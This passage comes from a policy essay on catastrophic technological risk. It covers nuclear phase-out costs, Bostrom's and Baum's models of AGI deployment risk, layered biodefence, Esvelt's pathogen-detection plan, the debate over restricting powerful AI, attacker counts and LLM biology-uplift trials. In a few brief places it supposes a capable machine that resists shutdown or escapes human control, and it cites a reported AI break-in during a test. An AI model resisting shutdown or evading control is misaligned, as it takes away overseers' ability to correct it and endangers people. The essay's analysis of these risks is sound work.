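Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha make such a comparison in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to estimate how the plants would have run if Germany had not closed reactors after Fukushima. Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. Their 2019 working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from some 1,100 extra air pollution deaths a year. The version published in 2022 gives €3 billion to €8 billion a year. They concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures were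 worthwhile.

Valued at $10 million each, 1,100 deaths a year amount to $11 billion, more than the standing programme's annual budget. If the programme had a hidden cost that large, its break-even probability would be about 1 in 9,500, and it would fail the cost-benefit test. Precaution can therefore plausibly cause enough deaths to reverse a close decision. But these studies concern a technology with decades of operating experience, whose accidents societies had survived, so they are weaker evidence about a new technology whose first serious accident might kill millions.

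### Life without the technology

Baum's great downside dilemma concerns technologies that would greatly improve life if they worked and might end civilisation if they failed. Baum compares the choice to Russian roulette. Most people would refuse to play for a million dollars, but someone penniless and ill might accept if the money would pay for a cure. Similarly, whether a civilisation should risk a technology depends partly on how bad life would be without it.

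He imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI capable across many domains, with a 50% chance of killing everyone. Without it, humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from other causes. If a successful AGI would remove those other dangers, launching it would raise the chance of survival from 40% to 50%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes this as a trade between state risks, which come from remaining in a vulnerable condition, and transition risks, which come from leaving it.

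Baum infers that reducing poverty and climate change could make people less willing to gamble on AGI. But he doesn't think hardship always justifies the gamble. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth, but if a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would climb rapidly. If civilisation could survive ordinary warming but not that rebound, Baum thinks it might be best not to spray, however painful the warming became. Other technologies, such as fusion power, don't pose this dilemma because they could bring large benefits without a significant risk of catastrophe.

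Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with roulette. He likens developing superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 more years on average without it. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 more years. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

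(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Discounting future years at 3% annually lowers the limit for the 1,400-year case to about 44%.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then calculates how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay without discounting is about eight months for a risk that starts at 20% and over nine years for one that starts at 50%. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he often favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries.

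The model counts only people now alive, and Bostrom says that an overall judgement would have to include other factors. If future generations count, extinction would lose far more than 40 years of life per living person. The model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies much like the certain death of 97% of people. Few people would accept an outcome in which 3% of humanity lived another 1,400 years and everyone else died today, even though the average would be 42 years, more than 40. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

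Even if Bostrom is right, his argument applies only to measures that would delay an enormous benefit. Checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences would probably not delay a cure for ageing by much.

### Whether people can survive the errors

Trial and error works only if enough people survive a mistake to learn from it and can act before it gets worse. In a letter written days after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, Wildavsky (1979, *Trial Without Error*) denied that the accident refuted his view, since accidents are part of life. People could learn from that accident. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978, *The Prophylactic Presidency*) had already accepted that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

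Each of the five technology families includes some errors that people can correct and some that they may not be able to correct:

| Family | Errors people can usually correct | Errors they may be unable to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | A failed therapy, or an infection confined to one laboratory | An engineered pathogen that spreads between people |
| Robotic | A drone or driverless-car crash | A capable machine that resists shutdown |
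| Nanotechnological | A toxic material that a company can withdraw | A self-copying device, if anyone ever builds one |
| Neuroscientific | A harmful drug or implant | Mind control that stops people from objecting to it |
| Informational | A network break-in that engineers can contain | The release of a dangerous AI model that anyone can copy |

Neuroscience comes closest to meeting the condition, because its errors usually affect individual patients and doctors can see them. Ordinary robots, non-replicating nanomaterials, most medical uses of genetics and most software also meet it, but engineered pathogens and self-copying machines don't. A government could therefore leave most of a field alone and restrict only the few lines of work whose errors could spread beyond control.

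An error is also not worth risking just because humanity would survive it. In the standing example, most people would survive the event and could learn from it, but the loss would equal the cost of running the original programme for 100,000 years.

Supporters answer that defences can improve as fast as threats. The biology that helps someone design a pathogen also helps others design a vaccine, and Bostrom expects that superintelligence could counter new bioweapons. This argument is more convincing for software, where a company can sometimes distribute a fix within days. Vaccines take longer, and defences against an engineered pathogen would have to reach people before the disease did. Regulators first authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and by then the official worldwide death toll was about 1.5 million.

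## Building defences and preparing for disaster

Supporters of the fifth answer would build defences before anyone needs them. They expect prevention to fail sooner or later, because it has to stop every person who might cause a catastrophe. Suppose one group a year tries to obtain the genes of a dangerous virus, and screening stops 99% of attempts. The chance that at least one group succeeds within a century is still 63%. Clean air and good masks protect people no matter who released the virus or whether the release was deliberate. They also work against ordinary diseases, and they don't require anyone to give up a line of research.

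Few of these writers would abandon prevention altogether. They disagree with the others mainly about where the next dollar should go.

### Three layers

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of protection. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe to recover. Humanity dies out only if all three fail, so the probability of extinction is

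*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance that the catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and *e* is the chance that it ends humanity if it becomes global. Preparedness strengthens the second and third layers.

If *c* is 1 in 10, *g* is 1 in 2 and *e* is 1 in 100, the chance of extinction is 1 in 2,000. Halving any of the three makes it 1 in 4,000. Percentage points are a poor way to compare reductions, because taking one point off *c* lowers the total risk by a tenth, while taking one point off *e* removes it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor the money can halve the most times. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 1 and hard to change, so they would spend mainly on deflecting asteroids and securing food, and little on lowering *g*.

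The event in the standing example would not end humanity, but its expected loss is also a product, the chance of the event times the deaths it would cause. If prevention cuts the chance by a fifth and preparedness cuts the deaths by a fifth, the remaining loss is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64% of the original. Together they remove 36% rather than 40%, because preparedness saves nobody in the catastrophes that prevention has already stopped.

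Splitting the money works better because spending on prevention has diminishing returns. The decision-maker buys the cheapest and most effective preventive measures first, so a second $10 billion spent on prevention might remove only a tenth of the remaining risk. Spending everything on prevention would then remove 28% of the loss, against 36% if she split the money. If the second $10 billion also removed a fifth of the remaining risk, she would get 36% either way, so the fact that the reductions multiply is not by itself a reason to split the money.

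Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that this holds only for a fairly large budget, as the example shows. Either programme alone saves an expected 1,019 lives a year, which barely justifies its $10 billion cost. Both together save 1,834 lives, worth $18.3 billion, but cost $20 billion, so on these figures she should buy only one.

### When one cause defeats several layers

The formula is correct as long as *g* and *e* describe the catastrophes that have already broken through the earlier layers. People go wrong when they estimate each layer's chance of failure in ordinary conditions and multiply the results. Suppose each layer fails one time in ten. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if half of each layer's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three, such as a major war, they fail together about one time in 20.

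The deadliest accident in aviation history, at Tenerife, began with a shared cause of this kind. A terrorist attack on another airport had diverted planes there, and because of the crowding, planes could not use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Two planes then collided on the runway. A deliberate attacker is even harder to plan for, because he can study the survivors' plans and adapt.

One layer of defence can also weaken another. Travel restrictions might slow an epidemic but delay research on a treatment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their model. They also consider it an open question whether governments do more good by reducing particular risks or by reducing problems, such as poor international cooperation, that weaken every layer.

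### A measure that pays whatever the probability

Now suppose the $10 billion of preparedness also saves a fifth of the people who would die in natural pandemics. If such pandemics have a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing a million people, they cause 10,000 expected deaths a year. Saving a fifth of those people is worth $20 billion a year, twice the cost, even if the invented technology turns out to be harmless.

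The table gives the expected net benefit per year.

| | If the chance is 1 in 1,000,000 | If the chance is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | −$9.8 billion | $190 billion |
| Preparedness that helps only against the invented event | −$9.8 billion | $190 billion |
| Preparedness that also helps in natural pandemics | $10.2 billion | $210 billion |

Someone who follows the expected-loss rule, minimax regret or maximin applied to expected losses would prefer the last measure to doing nothing, and so would someone who refuses to choose between the two probabilities. The argument needs a probability for natural pandemics, but history provides a better basis for estimating it. A figure of 1 in 100 seems cautious, since the influenza of 1918 and COVID-19 each killed far more than a million people.

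This result makes the original preventive programme harder to justify. Once preparedness has cut the toll to 80 million, prevention saves an expected 815 lives a year instead of 1,019, and is no longer worth its cost. She would need about 6.2% credence in the higher figure, up from 4.9%, to justify funding prevention as well as preparedness. Good defences therefore partly substitute for restraint, which is much of the reason they appeal to people who dislike it.

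### Delay, detect, defend

The biologist Kevin Esvelt gives the most detailed account of what such a measure would consist of in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He begins with vaccines, the usual defence, which he supports but doesn't think a country can rely on. Scientists can design a vaccine within a day of reading a virus's genome, and governments aim to have it ready within 100 days. But a hundred days after scientists sequenced the omicron variant of COVID-19, it had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe. A virus released in several airports at once would spread faster, and its maker might have designed it to resist known vaccines.

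He would first delay the danger through universal screening of DNA orders, insurance for catastrophic accidents, and a treaty against experiments that identify viruses capable of causing pandemics. He estimates that screening could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. These preventive measures are meant to buy time for the rest of the plan.

To detect a new pathogen early, laboratories would read all the genetic material in airport wastewater and look for fragments whose share is growing exponentially. Every pandemic pathogen contains genetic material and spreads exponentially at some stage, so this method can find one that nobody has seen before, even one that, like HIV, causes no symptoms for years. If infections double every three days, finding the pathogen three weeks earlier means the response begins when 1/128 as many people are infected. In 2022 Esvelt estimated that covering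 all 328 American ports of entry would cost under $1 billion a year, and a basic global network perhaps tens of millions. Scientists are still working out where best to look. SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded, published a comparison of sampling strategies for stealthy pathogens in 2024 and a paper on detecting viruses in indoor air in 2025.

Esvelt's proposed defence is to give respirators to the people who keep society running. He estimates that food, water, energy, policing, healthcare and critical manufacturing employ about a tenth of the American population, or roughly 34 million people. A government that spent $10 billion on masks for them could pay about $300 for each. He wants a comfortable powered respirator that an untrained person can wear for long periods. No such respirator existed in 2022, though he thought it needed no fundamental advance. Existing models protect well but imperfectly.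 By his rough estimate, someone in a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious doses, of which a well-fitted respirator would let through between one and six.

Carl Shulman, in *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks*, guesses that some rich countries could protect everyone to the standard of the most secure laboratories if they had years of warning, but only by mobilising on the scale of the Second World War. He doubts that any country would spend so much on a speculative risk.

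Disinfecting indoor air is the most promising part of the plan and also the least certain. Ultraviolet light at wavelengths of 200 to 230 nanometres kills airborne microbes but does not seem to penetrate the outer layer of skin or eyes. Lamps that produce it could run all day, whether or not anyone had noticed an outbreak. When Esvelt wrote, nobody had tested how much the lamps reduce transmission among people, and he wanted more safety studies before regulators raised the exposure limits.

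The lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres. Esvelt hoped that employers would pay for them to avoid sick leave, because common infections cost the United States about $2,000 per worker a year. But if ten people share that space, the lamps cost $1,000 to $2,000 per worker, so they would have to prevent at least half of those losses to pay for themselves. At 2022 prices, employers had little financial reason to install the lamps outside crowded rooms. Cheaper light-emitting diodes would change that, though Esvelt thought they had to become at least 50 times more efficient first.

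Defences can also discourage attacks. The United States has advertised its stockpile of smallpox vaccine partly for this reason. Esvelt thinks people who want mass death for its own sake will be deterred only if they believe every available method will fail, and no country's defences are near that standard.

### Paying for a century of quiet

Preparedness has to last until the disaster comes. If the chance of a natural pandemic is 1 in 100 each year, there is a 90% chance that the government will spend $100 billion over ten years without one occurring. An official who cuts the programme will probably look sensible for the rest of her career, because no pandemic is likely to occur in that time. On average, the government would spend $1 trillion before the first pandemic, when the programme would save 200,000 people.

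Those lives are worth $2 trillion at the decision-maker's valuation, so the programme is still worth its cost, but only if it works when needed. If masks perish and trained staff leave, so that preparedness saves a tenth of the victims instead of a fifth, the benefit from natural pandemics falls to $10 billion a year, which equals the cost. If it saves fewer than that, whether the programme is worth its cost again depends on the unknown probability.

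Political support for a defence can disappear before the equipment does. In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would wind down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, arguing that these vaccines protected too poorly against respiratory infections. Even if that judgement was right about existing diseases, the decision gave up some capacity to respond quickly to a new one. Defences that people use every day, such as clean indoor air, are less likely to lose support because people would notice if they stopped working.

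### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Supporters of differential technology development want protective technologies to arrive before the dangers they protect against. The philosopher Anders Sandberg credits Bostrom with the idea. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* starts from Bostrom's conjecture that if research continues, people will eventually acquire every important capability that is possible. If so, a ban can only postpone a dangerous technology, but people may still be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg suggests that the Americas might have escaped their worst epidemics if vaccines had come before long sea voyages.

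He distinguishes three kinds of protective technology:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, like the electronic locks that stop someone from using a nuclear weapon without authority.
- Defensive technologies leave it alone and reduce the harm, as respirators would in a pandemic.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do for coal.

Solar power is the best evidence that people can speed up a chosen technology. The price of panels has fallen by about 20% each time total shipments doubled, or almost 90% over ten doublings. Engineers are already developing encryption that quantum computers can't break, although no one yet has a quantum computer powerful enough to break today's encryption.

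Sandberg also points out that a good project needs only one willing funder. If ten foundations each have a 20% chance of backing it, the chance that at least one does is 89%. But a single laboratory can also defeat a ban. If ten laboratories each have a 20% chance of wrongly deciding to run a dangerous experiment, the chance that at least one runs it is the same.

In the standing example, each year sooner that the defence arrives saves an expected 1,019 lives, as many as a year of the preventive programme. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) also proposes delaying or halting some risky technologies, so the strategy includes some restraint. The paper first presented the strategy as a principle of responsible innovation, but a revised abstract describes it more modestly as one way to generate options, which policymakers should then assess by other means.

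The modesty is justified because people often misjudge what an invention will do. Hiram Maxim said that his machine gun would make war impossible. Soviet censors saw no military use for the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks a protective technology's effects are easier to predict when it acts directly on the problem and builds on something that already works. An air filter meets both conditions, but a general-purpose technology such as AI does not, since it can help attack as well as defence.

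Defensive research can also create the danger it is meant to reduce. Esvelt's main example is a programme to find animal viruses that could cause pandemics, so people can prepare for them. The researchers planned to publish the genomes in a list ranked by threat. He warns that once scientists publicly identify such a virus, thousands of people will have the skills to make it. In the standing example, a defence that cuts deaths by a fifth leaves expected deaths unchanged if the research behind it raises the chance of the event by a quarter. This risk is a strong reason to prefer filters, lamps and wastewater monitoring, which work against unknown viruses, so nobody has to discover which ones are worst.

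### Resilience or non-proliferation

For AI, the argument over defence is largely about who should have access to powerful models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor oppose non-proliferation, by which they mean limiting how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. They favour resilience, by which they mean any action taken in advance that leaves society better able to deal with harm. This is a broader definition than the one Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use.

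Their first argument against non-proliferation is that it would be hard to enforce. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever harsher controls to keep the technology scarce. A single leak of a model's trained parameters could defeat those controls, leaving a country that had relied on scarcity with little other protection. The few permitted models would also be used everywhere, so an attacker who found a flaw in one could exploit it in thousands of products, much as worms spread when most computers ran Microsoft Windows.

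Narayanan and Kapoor would put defences closer to the harm. A pathogen attack requires materials and equipment as well as information, and controls on materials and equipment work whether the information came from an AI model, a website or a textbook. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, recommends better screening of synthetic DNA orders. Such screening is also preventive action, so the dispute over AI is more about where to intervene, at the general-purpose tool or at the narrower steps that follow, than about whether to prevent attacks.

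They reject expected-loss calculations for AI because they think the probabilities have no sound basis. They look for policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their own view of AI is wrong. Their "no regret" measures include early warning systems, research on risks, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. A preparedness programme that also saves lives in natural pandemics would qualify for the same reason.

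Narayanan and Kapoor also want more competition and more openly released models, and they admit that both could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. But an openly released model can't be recalled, so changing course after its release would be too late.

They are confident partly because they expect developers to catch a misbehaving system in low-stakes settings before giving it consequential access. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against this, because it happened during a test. But people can reject the premise and still support much of the policy. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the policy conclusions may be correct because AI is abnormal, which makes it more important not to slow down defenders.

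Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is cybersecurity. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws faster than any human. Defenders benefited more, since they could examine their own systems from the inside and fix what they found. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers were ahead for a time, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are still poorly defended. They expect open models to trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so restrictions can give defenders only that much extra time. A company can repair its software in a few months, but equipping a country with respirators would take far longer.

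They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies almost alone. This weakens their case, because if governments are too disorganised to build defences, a cruder restriction that they can impose may protect people better in the meantime.

### Harms that leave no time

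How much a response can achieve depends on how the damage grows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish between events that are global from the start (such as an asteroid strike), events that grow in a few large steps (such as a nuclear war), and events that spread in many small steps (such as an epidemic). An epidemic offers the most chances to intervene, but it can still spread faster than people can respond if carriers go weeks before falling ill.

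The fastest harms require defences that are already working, such as germicidal lamps, rather than masks stored in a warehouse. Some writers propose permanently occupied underground refuges for the very worst cases, so that nobody has to reach them in time. Others think submarine crews and isolated peoples already provide most of that protection.

A capable machine that resisted human control would be harder to defend against than a virus, because it could search for the refuges. Sandberg thinks shaping such a system's motives is more feasible than confining it, and he would speed up research on how to shape them before the system exists. In his terms this is a safety technology, but it protects people by preventing the catastrophe, and there might be no second layer of defence if it failed.

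## How much destructive power individuals and small groups have gained

The five answers differ partly because their supporters picture risks of very different sizes. The standing example leaves the matter open, with a yearly chance of either one in a million or one in a thousand. To see what separates those figures, it helps to split the risk into parts that people can study one at a time:

yearly risk ≈ people able to cause the event × share of them who try in a year × chance that an attempt succeeds.

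Suppose that each year one in a million of the people able to make an attempt does so, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. The yearly risk is one in a million with 10 able people and one in a thousand with 10,000. The two figures could therefore describe the same technology before and after it spreads to a thousand times as many people. Even after it spread, there would be only about one attempt a century, so a decision-maker could not tell from several decades without an attempt which case she was in.

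### Counting the people who are able

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) models how long a technical civilisation can last, using *E*, the number of people or groups who control a means of ending civilisation, and *P*, the yearly chance that each one uses it. He assumes that the means never fails, so *P* is also the yearly chance that each one ends civilisation. The chance of surviving *y* years is then (1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*), and the median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (*E* × *P*) years.

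In one of his examples, 10,000 people are able to end civilisation, and each has a one in 10 million chance of doing so in a given year. That again makes the yearly risk one in a thousand. Civilisation would have an even chance of lasting 700 years and a 1% chance of ending within ten.

To estimate *E*, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found over 1.5 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. If all 180,000 people had the means, and *P* were still one in 10 million, the median survival time would be 39 years.

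But the search counts people with relevant experience, and none of them is known to have a weapon that could end civilisation. Sotos assumes that someone will discover a technique these people could exploit, and he accepts that far fewer people engineer artificial organisms today. His figure is better read as the size of the pool from which people able to use such a technique might come. The model is more useful for showing the effect of growth in that pool. If a constant *E* gives a median survival time of 600 years, growth of 1% a year reduces it to about 190 years.

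Sotos did not measure *P*. He describes an earlier model by Cooper in which each of 10 billion people has a one in 10 million chance each year of releasing a deadly agent. That would mean about 1,000 attacks in the first year, and nothing like that has been recorded. Either very few people can release such an agent at present, or those who can are much less willing to do so than Cooper assumed.

### Who would try

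The philosopher Phil Torres complained that writers on catastrophe had studied the weapons and neglected the people who might use them. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, sorts the possible culprits into five types:

- superintelligent machines, which might destroy humanity while pursuing some other goal;
- idiosyncratic actors, such as school shooters, who act on a private grievance;
- ecoterrorists, who want to end industrial civilisation or the human species;
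- religious terrorists, above all those who believe they are fighting the last battle of history;
- rogue states.

Most violent groups are not on the list. Political terrorists want to change the world and expect to live in it afterwards. Anyone trying to cause human extinction would have to want both to kill everyone else and to die, and Torres found no notable group that had wanted both. Torres thinks the idiosyncratic actors are the most numerous type.

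The event in the standing example requires a less extreme motive, because someone could want 100 million deaths and still hope to survive. Torres's evidence about motive is also indirect. He says the two Columbine killers and Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", would probably have pressed a doomsday button, but this is a guess, since they never had the choice. The 2009 essay cited Kaczynski and other bombers because they succeeded, often repeatedly, before anyone identified them. They are good evidence that a few people will persist in killing strangers, but their victims numbered in the dozens or hundreds at most.

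The share who try is the least known of the three terms in the model. Researchers can count laboratories and watch whether volunteers complete a procedure, but they can't run a trial to measure willingness to kill millions. A survey could not reliably detect such willingness if only one person in a million had it.

The model also treats ability and willingness as unrelated, which may be its worst simplification. Sotos mentions the extreme case of someone who learns the necessary skills in order to end civilisation. One such person with a 10% chance of success each year would create a yearly risk a hundred times the higher figure in the standing example. Long training probably keeps most people like that out of the able group. A new technology that shortens the training would enlarge the group and weaken this filter, so the risk could grow faster than the number of able people. Bostrom's "vulnerable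 world hypothesis" rests on a similar concern, that a large enough population will always include someone willing.

### What small groups have managed so far

The National Defense University's *A Policymakers Guide* claims that any hostile group, state or individual can now kill as many people as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did, about 3,000, or far more. Past biological and chemical attacks by small groups give that claim little support.

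Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to set off the apocalyptic war it expected, came closest to the attacker that people fear. It had money, trained scientists and several years in which the police did not stop it. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and sickening up to 5,000, by Torres's figures. Its attempts to use biological weapons caused no known deaths. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his co-authors interviewed former members for a 2011 study of the cult. They concluded that chemical weapons were probably easier for such a group to make than biological ones, and that the cult had struggled to spread either kind effectively.

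The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, he already had the skills, material and laboratory access that an outsider would lack. But anthrax does not spread from person to person, and someone who mails a few letters is probably not trying to kill millions.

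His case allows a very rough check on the share who try. If one of Sotos's 180,000 experienced authors has made a biological attack in 25 years, about one in 4.5 million does so each year, which is within a factor of five of the one in a million assumed above. A single case can't support a much more precise estimate, and this check counts an attack of any size as an attempt at catastrophe.

The failures also don't show how often an attempt would succeed. If each attempt had a one in ten chance of success, five in a row would still probably all fail. At Columbine, the killers' propane bombs did not go off. If they had, all 488 people in the cafeteria might have died. Small groups often fail because of ordinary mistakes like this, which a later group may avoid.

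In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, gives a deeper reason for failure. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and from colleagues and can't fully write down. She found that even large state programmes lost time when they moved work to a new site or when secrecy kept scientists from talking to each other. A hidden group has fewer colleagues to learn from and more need for secrecy. This weakens Joy's prediction that knowledge alone would be enough, at least if "knowledge" means what someone can read.

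Small teams of professionals can now do dangerous biological work that once needed a national weapons programme. In 2011 two research groups showed that they could make a bird-flu virus more transmissible, and in 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had synthesised an extinct relative of smallpox. These teams worked openly in good laboratories, so their results don't show that a few angry outsiders could repeat the work.

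Accidents need no willing attacker, so the middle term of the model does not apply to them. Torres thinks that many more people could cause a catastrophe by mistake than would cause one on purpose. A possible precedent is an influenza pandemic of the late 1970s, which Sotos says came from a strain preserved in a laboratory and whose descendants circulated for 30 years. If so, a laboratory could already start a pandemic by accident half a century ago. The number of places where this could happen has grown since then.

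### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2017 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against Martin Rees's prediction of a million casualties by 2020, with the winnings to go to charity. Pinker would lose if one biological attack or accident caused that many casualties in the space of six months, provided the six months had begun by the end of 2020.

*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), which Rees wrote with his opponent, sets out both sides. Pinker's argument resembles the model above. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that fewer still also have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a pathogen. He added that plots tend to fail because of mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance, and that pessimists get more credit than they deserve because they seem responsible. Rees replied that rare, extreme events dominate the total risk, so a long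 period of improvement can give false confidence, and that even one successful plot is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

COVID-19 then caused more than a million confirmed deaths in the second half of 2020 alone. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But the two men agreed to wait because they could not rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan.

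In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win their bet if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Ridley (2024) went through the list that December in *Wuhan wager* and expected none of the agencies to do so. Some had expressed no view, and one, Public Health England, no longer existed. Ridley thought Rees had been right but therefore expected Pinker to win. Pinker told Ridley that he would put the chance of a leak at 0.6.

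In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that COVID more likely originated in a laboratory (Klepper 2025, *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*). This judgment came after the bet's deadline, and the CIA was not on the bet's list of health agencies. Pinker wins the bet on the agreed terms, but those terms depended on what health agencies were willing to state, and the origin of the virus is still in dispute.

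If the virus did leak, it was the "bioerror" Rees described, although professional scientists at an established institute would have made the mistake. If it did not, the years without a catastrophe are still evidence against the upper end of his estimate that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. At the rates assumed above, a million able people would create a yearly risk of 10%, making a catastrophe within 18 years about 85% likely. With 5,000 able people, it would be less than 1% likely, so its absence is hardly evidence against the lower end.

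### What forecasters estimate

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament that was larger than the informal Oxford survey of 2008. It compared the forecasts of specialists with those of superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is close to the billion deaths in one of the Oxford questions. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a forum post on the tournament, gives the median forecasts for engineered pathogens. The table also converts each forecast into a constant yearly chance.

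| | Chance by 2100 | Equivalent yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference (2008), a billion deaths | At least 10% | About 1 in 900 |
| Biorisk experts (2022), a tenth of humanity | 3% | About 1 in 2,600 |
| Superforecasters (2022), a tenth of humanity | 0.8% | About 1 in 10,000 |

The two later groups were much further apart on extinction, with a median of 1% among the experts and 0.01% among the superforecasters. They differed least on natural pathogens, where history offers the most cases to learn from, and both put the risk of a catastrophe at about 1%.

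Even the superforecasters' figure is twice the break-even probability in the standing example, and it is for an event that would kill several times as many people. But the tournament question covered engineered pathogens from any source, including states. Estimating the risk from small groups would require subtracting the states' share, which is also a guess.

For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, a tenth of the death toll that counts as a catastrophe here. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a written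 test of laboratory problem-solving.

The participants also forecast the risk with various safeguards in place. In the simple model, a fivefold rise is hard to undo because safeguards would have to stop four out of five of the people who could otherwise act, or four out of five of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

The forecast depends on a link between doing well on a written test and helping someone in a laboratory, which hardly anyone had measured directly. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, had found that studies of AI and biological risk were at an early stage, often speculative and limited in their methods.

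### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They had the models' safety classifiers switched off, so those filters can't explain a weak result. The staff who judged the work did not know which group had produced it.

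Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Experts had predicted 27%, and superforecasters had predicted 12%.

The trial had so few successes that its headline result is only weak evidence that the models had no effect. If the models had doubled a novice's odds, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Other measurements point to a modest benefit. People with language models got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

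The models often supplied wrong information on the task that needed genetic sequences, and novices could not always tell. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits Ouagrham-Gormley's point that some skills are easier to show than to describe. The researchers had expected tacit knowledge to make growing cells hard, but more than half of the internet group learned to do it without a teacher. Tacit knowledge seems to be a much higher barrier for some steps than for others.

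In the running example, a multiplier of 1.4 hardly matters. It would raise a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 700, but the decision-maker's two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000. Even a multiplier of 2.6, the top of the range, would leave most of her uncertainty in place.

The trial covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. The novices did not have to obtain a laboratory, equipment or materials, combine the tasks into one project, or hide it from the police. Their success rates are therefore too high as a guide to real attackers. The trial may also understate the effect of AI. The volunteers worked alone for four hours a day and could not study at home. A trained biologist could use a model's advice better because she would notice more of its mistakes. Developers have also released several generations of stronger models since the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues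 warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

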